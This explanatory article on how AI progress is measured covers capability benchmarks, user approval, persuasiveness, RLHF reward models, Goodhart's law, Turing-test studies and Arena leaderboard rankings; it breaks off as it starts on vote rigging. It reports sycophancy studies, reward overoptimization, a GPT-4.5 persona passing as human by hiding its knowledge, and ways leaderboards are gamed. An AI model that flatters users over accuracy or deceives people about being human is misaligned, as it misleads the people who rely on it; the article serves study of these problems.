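# Measuring AI progress: capability tests, user approval and persuasiveness, and how approval metrics are gamed

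## What do capability, approval and persuasiveness each measure?

Developers, customers and researchers judge large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in three main ways. A capability benchmark checks whether a model does a task correctly. User approval is any sign that people like what the model produces. Persuasiveness is how far the model's messages change what people believe or do. Improving a model often raises all three, but one rises without the others often enough that a claim about progress means little unless we know which one went up.

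Suppose someone with a bad cold takes two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen). An hour later they find a cold-and-flu sachet containing another 1,000 mg of paracetamol and ask a chatbot whether they can drink that too. Answer A briefly says no, because the sachet contains the same drug, and tells them to wait at least four hours after the tablets and stay under the daily limit on the packet. Answer B is three polished paragraphs. It praises the user for checking and wishes them a quick recovery, but it wrongly says that the doses don't add up, on the grounds that the body absorbs tablets and hot drinks by separate routes.

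### Three ways to score the same two answers

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a check that does not depend on whether anyone likes the output. Here the check is an answer key containing "no, wait four hours", so Answer A gets the point and Answer B gets nothing, however kind it was. For computer code, the check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes the best-known example, SWE-bench, which has 2,294 problems from real open-source Python projects and uses each project's own tests to check whether a model's fix works.

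Advice is harder to check because its worth may only show up later. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a position paper for a machine-learning workshop, proposes grading advice by outcomes that evaluators fix in advance, such as whether the business survived or the patient recovered. Kazeev and Phan concede that somebody still has to choose the outcome. One evaluator might grade advice about schooling by later earnings and another by the student's independence.

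The answer key also doesn't measure clarity. Answer A would still get the point if it were correct but so muddled that a feverish reader drank the sachet anyway.

To measure approval, we show both answers to the person with the cold and ask which is better. They are tired and in a hurry, and Answer B looks more thorough and sounds nicer, so they may well pick it. Their vote is an accurate record of what they liked but poor evidence about paracetamol, since they asked because they did not know the answer.

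Measuring persuasiveness requires a comparison with people who never saw the message. A researcher could randomly divide volunteers into three groups, give one group Answer A, another Answer B and the third, the control group, an unrelated text, and then ask everyone how safe it would be to drink the sachet now, from 0 to 100. Suppose the control group averages 50, the readers of Answer A average 20 and the readers of Answer B average 85. Answer A has then lowered the average by 30 points and Answer B has raised it by 35. Answer B is more persuasive, and the procedure doesn't detect that it moved belief in the wrong direction. Measuring behaviour would require recording what the volunteers went on to do, which is more work and in this case would also be unethical.

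Approval and persuasion are different, though easily confused. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, conclude that leaderboards based on user votes "measure the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users". That is fair in the everyday sense of persuasiveness, since Answer B did win somebody over. But a user who was already certain that the sachet was safe would like Answer B without changing their beliefs, so approval would be high with no persuasion. Conversely, a pharmacist who snaps "don't you dare" annoys the customer but persuades them to leave the sachet in the drawer.

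### What people can know when they give approval

Approval data comes in several forms, and they differ a good deal in how much the person could have known.

| Form | Who gives it | When | What that person can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | A paid rater, a user of the product, or a visitor to a public voting site | Right after reading both | How the answers read, plus whatever they already knew about the subject |
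| Thumbs up or down | The minority of users who bother to click | Right after one answer | Whether it seems helpful, with nothing to compare it with |
| Star rating | A paid rater or a user | Often at the end of a conversation | Whether the exchange went well, and sometimes whether a quick fix worked |
| Return visit | Any user, without meaning to give feedback | Days or weeks later | Possibly how the advice turned out, though habit also brings people back |
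| Weekly users | Nobody in particular: the company counts accounts | Over a week | Nothing that anyone could trace to a single answer |

The first three are deliberate judgements. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a similar set (comparisons, ratings and yes/no verdicts) as training data. The most familiar public example of voting is Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Developers collect the same kind of vote inside their own products. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a case where ChatGPT offered its author two answers so similar in content that choosing between them was nearly arbitrary. It adds that researchers have not studied well how small changes to the voting screen affect people's choices.

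Even a sensible vote carries very little information. A statistical survey with the same title as that textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on model answers. Two models are asked if they know who the president of South Africa is. One replies "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, mentions that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more careful in tone. The preference label records only the choice, not the reason for it.

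Waiting longer before asking does not always help. Taking one dose of paracetamol too early will usually do a healthy adult no harm. The person who followed Answer B will probably wake up feeling better, think well of the chatbot and come back next week, and the company will count them as a weekly user. They may repeat the mistake on a day when they have taken far more paracetamol.

### How approval becomes a training signal

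Developers also train models on approval. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual process, which it credits to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The developer starts with a model that can already produce text. The model generates candidate answers to a prompt, and people say which of two they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Human comparisons are the bottleneck, so the second model's predictions replace them during most of the training.

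That second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73% of raters will choose the leader. So if 73 of every 100 raters prefer Answer B, the wrong answer about the sachet, a reward model that fits their votes well will score it about one point above Answer A. That score combines everything the raters responded to, including accuracy, warmth and length. If the raters had been pharmacists, Answer A would presumably have scored higher. Kazeev and Phan doubt that hiring better raters would solve the problem in general, because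 as models move into subjects beyond the raters' expertise, the raters judge quality by fluency, confidence and length.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attributes to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. To separate sycophancy from ordinary error, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model as sycophantic only if it answers a neutral prompt correctly but echoes a user who has the fact wrong. A chatbot meets that test if it gets the sachet question right when someone simply asks, but wrong when someone writes "I'm sure the sachet is fine, isn't it?", whereas one that is wrong both times is just mistaken. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*,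 point out that the word "sycophancy" has historically implied calculated insincerity for personal gain, and *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that a language model has no interests to advance and is better described as complacent. These objections don't affect the neutral-prompt test, which doesn't depend on the model having a motive.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or optimises in place of the one they care about. User approval is a proxy when the user wants a correct answer, and a benchmark score is a proxy when a buyer wants general competence. The best-known warning about proxies, Goodhart's law, comes from British monetary policy.

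Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that around 1970, as an economist at the Bank of England, he helped to estimate how much money people wanted to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The Bank used it as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could control it. The new policy took effect in 1971. Over the next two years the broad money supply, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than the relationship implied, even with interest rates at 13% by the autumn of 1973. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. He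 also noticed that in most developed countries the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

Charles Goodhart originally stated his law as a joke, in a footnote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his wording, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* was about audit in British universities, though *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern.

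Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but probably too strong. A post on the newsletter Back of Mind, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. It is therefore unlikely that he thought every target ruins its measure. "Tends to lose its value" is closer to what he claimed, and how much value a measure loses depends on the kind of pressure put on it.

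One kind is selection among noisy scores. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of a chatbot, collects votes on each and releases the top scorer. In the simplest model that Manheim and Garrabrant give, the score is true quality plus random error, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. If quality and luck follow bell curves of equal width, a version that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. This happens without any cheating, and the winner's expected quality is still higher than that of a version picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. It suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to overcome, since a statistician who knows how noisy the scores are can lower the estimate of the winner's quality to account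 for luck.

Developers can also exploit the scorer deliberately. A developer who learns that hurried voters like praise, length and a confident tone can supply all three, and can end up with a chatbot full of answers like B. The score can then keep rising while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the general problem with a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Collecting more votes does not solve the problem, because a larger sample averages out luck but not a weakness for Answer B that voters share.

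Training can produce something similar without anyone planning it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper distinguishes this from deliberate manipulation by the language model, which it considered beyond the ability of the models in its experiments.

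### When approval is the goal

For some requests, approval measures the goal itself, because the user wants something they like. When someone asks for a funnier wedding toast or a gentler tone, their own verdict is about the best evidence of whether the response succeeded. The same is mostly true of companionship, but someone might enjoy every evening with a chatbot and still regret having spent a year that way. In that case, their rating of each evening is a proxy for what they would say on reflection.

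A rough test is whether the person would change their vote on learning some fact. The user who chose Answer B would do so after talking briefly to a pharmacist, but no fact would change the vote of the person who preferred the funnier toast. Kazeev and Phan discuss using a version of this test to collect better feedback, by asking raters what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They call this a real but partial improvement, because raters' existing beliefs can influence their answers and accuracy would still depend on someone's preference.

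Most requests mix the two. Kazeev and Phan separate adapting the presentation from changing the answer. This distinction is workable for the cold sufferer, since a chatbot could give Answer A's content with Answer B's kindness. Users' votes are a good way to choose between a blunt and a friendly wording of "wait four hours". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places the start of sycophancy at the point where accommodating the user compromises the answer's integrity.

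Some choices about how a chatbot should answer are neither questions of fact nor matters of taste, such as whether its answer to a simple dosing question should also urge the user to see a doctor, and how strongly. A more cautious chatbot will help catch a few serious illnesses but will also send many people with colds to a doctor. Kazeev and Phan would leave such trade-offs to people's differing values, provided the facts stay right. But users can only weigh this trade-off sensibly if they have some idea how often a cold turns out to be something worse, which they may not know.

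## How has the focus of evaluation shifted between tests and users?

The first famous proposal for judging machine intelligence relied on a human judge rather than an answer key. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) set aside the question "Can machines think?" and described a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He thought it absurd to settle what "think" means by surveying the public, but his own method also depends on opinion, that of one person judging a conversation.

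A machine that does well at this game has convinced someone of something false, so the game is closer to a measure of persuasiveness than to a capability benchmark. Some critics have long called it too easy because human judges are fallible, while others call it too hard because the machine has to deceive and the person only has to be honest.

### ELIZA and the 19-year-old

The standard example of people misjudging a program dates from the 1960s. ELIZA, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. People still credited it with humanlike qualities, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect.

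Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, have since run Turing's test with both ELIZA and modern language models. Their paper *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a simplified version in which each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people only 67%.

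A year later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported on the harder three-party version. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games. Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona to play. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

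| System | Persona? | Both groups | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine well over half the time, so they were not just guessing, which would have put every figure near 50%. In both groups, they found GPT-4.5 with a persona more convincing than the human it was compared with, over chats with a median length of eight messages.

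The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly replies in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. Adding it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without any change to the model. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether the credit goes to the model or to whoever wrote the prompt, since being easy to prompt is part of what makes these models flexible. That is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person. But the success rate is a poor guide to what the model knows, because the model was prompted to hide most of its knowledge.

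Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that the witness did not know something an AI should know. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures humanlikeness, not intelligence. They add that stylistic tricks cannot fully explain a machine's success, since it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

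### The benchmark years

Researchers had moved to fixed tests for measuring progress long before a machine passed Turing's test. In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate to about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. Such results were persuasive because anyone could run the same test on the same pictures and compare.

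Language researchers built their own benchmarks. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tasks in understanding English, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models exceeded its estimate of human performance in little more than a year. MMLU, released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3 got about 44% right that year, and OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-4 in March 2023.

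Researchers call a test saturated when every leading model scores near the top, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU also omit most of what a chatbot does, such as writing a decent letter to a landlord or keeping track of what the user said five messages ago.

### Why the Berkeley researchers turned to votes

In March 2023 LMSYS, a research group led from UC Berkeley, announced a chatbot called Vicuna and needed a way to compare it with others. It opened Chatbot Arena on 3 May. *Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025), a study of the site by a University of Manchester researcher, gives the founders' reasons. ZDNet Korea, which used two chatbots to help produce its article on the study, reports that the group had decided public benchmarks were no longer enough for improving chatbots and saw a basic mismatch between what those benchmarks measured and how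 useful people found a chatbot.

These are separate arguments, and only the mismatch supports voting. A saturated test can be replaced with a harder one. ZDNet Korea gives the example of GPQA, a set of expert-level questions on which the best AI scores rose from 31% in 2023 to 87% in 2025. Although scores rose very fast, the test still separated models for a couple of years. But if what matters is how useful users find a model, a test with an answer key can't measure that, even with harder questions.

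The group also had a practical reason to rely on ordinary users, who were available in large numbers and cost nothing. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder, said that almost all the experts the group asked to grade answers declined for lack of time. The researchers also considered using an AI judge, but it favoured long answers and struggled with mathematics and reasoning. Anastasios Angelopoulos, another co-founder, has since defended the use of ordinary users on principle, arguing that people can have valuable opinions without a PhD. His argument plainly holds for tone or layout, but less so for the expert-level questions in GPQA.

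The founders expected their voters to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers, and they foresaw a skewed sample and attempts at manipulation. The site still grew from 4,700 votes at launch to 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, according to a timeline in *Gaming the Arena*, a digest of Hind's paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give it more independence.

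### Arena ranks at launch events

By spring 2025, developers were using the Chatbot Arena ranking to sell models. Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the site under the codename "nebula", and in March it took first place in every category. It led by close to 40 points, which on the usual Elo scale means voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 56% of the time. Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* (2025) called the ranking "a clear sign of its quality and versatility". At a Google event in May, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, introduced the model as first across the Arena leaderboard.

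That presentation is one of Hind's main pieces of evidence for what he calls "arena-ization", the spread of gladiator-style contests as the way to evaluate AI. He argues that a desire to capture attention, both inside and outside the AI community, drives this spread. In ZDNet Korea's account of his argument, preference votes are to AI companies what circulation is to newspapers and ratings are to television. He also warns that small changes in rank start to look like meaningful advances, and that developers then focus on edging past the leader.

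Hind's study is a technography, a close description of one technology and how people use it. It is good evidence of what companies choose to advertise, but it cannot establish that models became less useful as a result. A company can also advertise a rank that its model would have earned anyway.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Chatbot Arena scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique best known for its findings on private testing, suggests that many of the site's problems emerged gradually as the ranking became important to developers.

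Some people who distrusted Arena's votes wanted a different measure based on users rather than a return to exams. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested ranking models by how much customers use them on OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models. Those customers have real work to do and their own private tests, so their choices reflect both capability and cost. At the end of April 2025, OpenRouter's most-used model for the month was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked 20th on Arena. The gap could arise without any gaming of Arena, since businesses may keep using a model they have already built into their software after a better one appears. Willison pointed out another weakness of usage rankings, that a single large customer could shift the whole table by changing models.

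### What companies emphasised in 2025 and 2026

Reports of launches from 2025 and from October 2026 emphasize quite different things. *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains*, a newsletter item, describes the June 2025 upgrade, and PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes the three later launches.

| Launch | Put first | Also reported |
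|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google, May 2025 event | First place across the Arena leaderboard | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro upgrade, Google, June 2025 | Arena score up 24 points to 1470, and up 35 to 1443 for web development | Strong results on tests of coding, science and reasoning |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI, 23 October 2026 | Gains in coding, 3D creation and financial research | Demonstrations including a linked financial model and a sourced industry report |
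| GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI, 26 October 2026 | Half the price of its predecessor | Computer tasks such as form-filling done over three times faster than by OpenAI's larger models; errors on an internal benchmark down from 53.6% to 16.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Google, 28 October 2026 | Finding and fixing security flaws in software | First on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 59 |

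The Artificial Analysis index combines results from several capability benchmarks. PYMNTS mentions no vote-based rank for any of the three 2026 models and describes them mostly by the work they do and what they cost. This evidence is only suggestive, because five launches are a small sample, a journalist may not present points in the company's order, and a business outlet has its own reasons to lead with price.

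The change fits what developers now sell. In early 2023, chatbots mostly produced answers that a user could read in a minute. An agent is a model that works through a long job with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and a user who glances at its final message may not know whether it finished the job. Evaluators have responded with longer and harder tasks. In March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for those tasks.

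Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced a series of games between models, beginning with a chess exhibition for eight of them in August 2025. The rules of each game determine the winner, so no user votes are needed. The test gets harder as the opponents improve, so it should not saturate as MMLU did. How far skill at chess carries over to business or science is an open question, though Google argues that they require similar planning and adaptation under pressure.

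### Votes after the return to tasks

Voting remains the main measure where there is no answer key. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, describes arena rankings as the de facto "gold standard" for comparing them overall. One arena, run by Alibaba, requires at least 10,000 anonymous comparisons before it reports a model's score. The survey also notes that because every data point needs a human vote, developers cannot use an arena to check each small change during development, and they rely on more structured comparisons to find out which abilities differ.

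Arena itself has moved somewhat towards tests. It launched Code Arena in November 2025 for models that build and debug whole web applications. In July 2026 it added a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as preference, and then automatic scores that give a model a provisional rating while votes accumulate. It now also ranks agents, partly by whether they complete their tasks.

Users still vote on developers' new models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, joined the web-development ranking on 7 October 2026 and the text and agent rankings a day later.

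ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon as first with Arena's text voters for 23–29 November, at 1527 points. This matches the benchmark result, since Google had presented the model as first on the Artificial Analysis index. PYMNTS names OpenAI and Anthropic as leaders on that index for most of the year, but OpenAI had no model in the text top ten that week. It had four in the top ten for web development, with GPT-6 Astra the highest at sixth.

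A newer model can rank below an older one from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which ITHome describes as built mainly for agentic coding and multi-step reasoning, was 30th on Arena's text ranking with 1482 points, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh with 1503. Perhaps the newer model is slightly worse at chatting, or perhaps its improvements don't show up in the kinds of questions people ask on Arena. The gap is also small, since a 21-point difference corresponds to voters preferring the older model about 53 times in 100. First and tenth place on the text ranking were only 26 points apart.

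### Arena as a business

Chatbot Arena became a company called LMArena in April 2025. It had a million visitors a month at the time, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The next month it raised $100 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. In September it launched its first paid product, which provides AI developers and other businesses with evaluations based on feedback from the site's users. It shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, saying it had outgrown the "LM", for "language model". By then its users were also comparing images and video.

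| | May 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Over 3 million | 50 million more since May 2025 | Over 82 million | – |
| Monthly users or visitors | About 1 million (April) | Over 5 million | Over 10 million | "Tens of millions" |
| Annualised revenue | No paid product yet | Over $30 million (December) | $100 million | – |
| Funding round | $100 million | $150 million | – | $200 million |
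| Valuation | $600 million | $1.7 billion | – | $3.1 billion |

Most of these figures are the company's own. The January figures come from its announcements, including a press release by LMArena (2026), and the June figures come from *$100M in eight months* by Angelopoulos, who is now chief executive. The October round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, appears in Arena's news listing and in UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The revenue is less secure than the word "annualised" may suggest. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur as subscription income does.

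Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy because it gives people representation. However, anyone can vote, and nobody selects the voters to resemble the people who use AI. The site has over ten million visitors a month, so its voters are probably a much broader group than the enthusiasts and researchers the founders expected in 2023, but because they are volunteers, they could still differ from people who don't vote.

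The company also earns money from some of the developers it ranks. The January press release names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models, including for user preferences. This is an obvious conflict of interest, although Arena has a strong commercial reason to protect its reputation for neutrality. The arrangement also lets developers optimize their models for the same kind of votes that determine their rankings. The company has defended this since 2025, when LMArena wrote that if testing before release helps models to suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing!"

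## How do votes become a ranking, and how easily can the votes be rigged?

An Arena score starts with a person typing a prompt, such as a request for a polite email asking a landlord to fix the heating. The site shows answers from two models side by side and hides the models' names until the user votes. The user can choose one answer, call it a tie or leave without voting. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports that the site favours new models and pairs whose relative strength is still unclear, but that it doesn't publish the exact rule.

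### From votes to scores

Each vote records which two models met and which one won, with a tie counting as half a win for each. Ranking models by the share of votes they win could favor those that faced weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that developers also use for reward models. It gives each model one score and finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. If a model has won more often than its score predicts, given the opponents it met, the fitting process raises its score. At the best fit, each model's actual number of wins equals the predicted number.

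*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site originally used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo adjusts both players' scores after every match, so recent games count for more. This suits chess because players improve and decline. A released model is supposed to stay the same, so it is better suited to Bradley–Terry, which gives old and new votes equal weight.

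Arena still displays its scores on the Elo scale. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the displayed scores of models A and B, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The Elo formula gives the same curve as the reward-model formula, in different units. One point on the reward model's scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. For a 50-point Elo lead, 50/400 is 0.125, 10^−0.125 is about 0.75, and 1/(1 + 0.75) is about 0.57, so the leader should win about 57% of pairings.

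| Lead in points | Pairings the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between scores matter, so someone has to set one model's score by hand and calculate the others relative to it. Arena can also adjust the scores for the length and formatting of answers, which it calls style control.

### The two votes that changed first place

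Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that deleting as few as two of the 57,477 votes in an early Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to move the top model out of first place.

Two versions of GPT-4 led that ranking, and in each of the deleted votes one of them had lost to a much weaker open model. One voter had asked how to write Python code that other people could install, and the other, a student, had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and both times it picked GPT-4's as the one a typical user would have preferred. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick of MIT, suggests that such voters may have misclicked or not been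 paying attention.

There are about 1.65 billion ways to pick two votes from 57,477, and far more ways to pick ten, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then delete the votes that contribute most and refit the ranking to check that the order changes. This check rules out false alarms, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order. They applied the method to several AI rankings and, for comparison, to two sports.

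| Ranking | Who judged | Results deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
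| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Mostly graduate students | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, the most stable of the AI rankings, uses 80 questions that its designers wrote to separate strong models from weak ones. Huang and colleagues think these questions and the more skilled judges probably explain its stability. That's plausible, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and its top two may have been further apart than the two versions of GPT-4.

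The basketball result suggests that the cause is close competition at the top rather than something specific to chatbots. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data. They then had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to delete 63, which is still only about 0.1% of the votes.

The ranking was more stable when votes were deleted at random. Deleting a random 1%, or about 575 votes, left the same model first in 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in all 100 on every other ranking in the table. So the order was not just noise, although the top two models were close enough for a couple of unusual votes to decide which came first. The order of two such close models matters very little to a buyer choosing between them, but it matters more to the company that can advertise first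 place.

Arena also calculates ranks that allow for uncertainty. Each model gets a range of plausible scores, and its rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own, so several models can share first place. This helps, but in the same Chatbot Arena data, deleting 29 votes changed which models were in first place. The ranges show how much the scores might vary with a different random sample of votes, not whether a few particular votes decided the order.

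These datasets are old, and a ranking with millions of votes would usually take more deletions to change. But more votes don't widen the gaps between models' scores. The 26-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text ranking in late November 2026 means the leader should beat the tenth model only about 54% of the time.

### How a third model changes the order of two others

The order of two models can also depend on which other models are in the ranking. This is because the Bradley–Terry model is related to the Borda count, a much older voting system in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it. The Borda count therefore ranks candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to a rival.

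*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank options in the same order as a Borda count, provided that all pairs are compared equally often. The paper is about reward models, but the same mathematics applies to a leaderboard.

When all models meet equally often, the scores rank them by average win rate. Suppose A has a higher score than B. A is then predicted to do better than B against every other model and to win most of its matches with B, so A has more predicted wins in total. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so A must also have won more matches.

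Suppose models A and B split their matches evenly. If they are the only models in the ranking, they tie. Then a third model, C, is added, and voters prefer A to C 70% of the time but B to C only 40% of the time.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 50% | – | 40% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 60% | – | 45% |

Adding C raises A's average from 50% to 60% and lowers B's to 45%. The fit now puts A about 70 points ahead of B. A gap of that size wrongly predicts that A will beat B 60% of the time, when they still split their matches evenly.

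The prediction fails because real models are good at different things, so one score per model cannot describe all three results. If models differed only in overall strength, two evenly matched models would do equally well against C, and adding C would make no difference.

A's better record against C is a sensible reason to place A higher if people might otherwise use C. But this means a model's rank also depends on which other models are in the ranking, so someone who can influence that selection, or the votes on other models, can influence the rank.

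Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (November 2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for this effect in a public Arena dataset of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models, with no known cheating. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and checked whether the remaining models changed order. A single family's presence could move another model by one to four places. Some of this movement was noise, since deleting the same number of random votes also shuffles the ranking. But a few families, including the ChatGPT and Llama models, boosted other models by more than random deletions could.

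Arena does not pair models equally often, so its rankings match the Borda count only approximately. Fleisig and colleagues still suspected that Arena-style rankings would share the Borda count's known weaknesses, and tested three ways to exploit them.

### Dishonest votes

The simplest way to rig a ranking is to vote for a favoured model whenever it appears. Names are hidden until after the vote, so a cheat has to recognise the model from its answers. Researchers have shown that this is often possible. The bigger obstacle is that the model rarely appears. With about 190 models on the site in early 2025, a given model took part in only about 1% of pairings.

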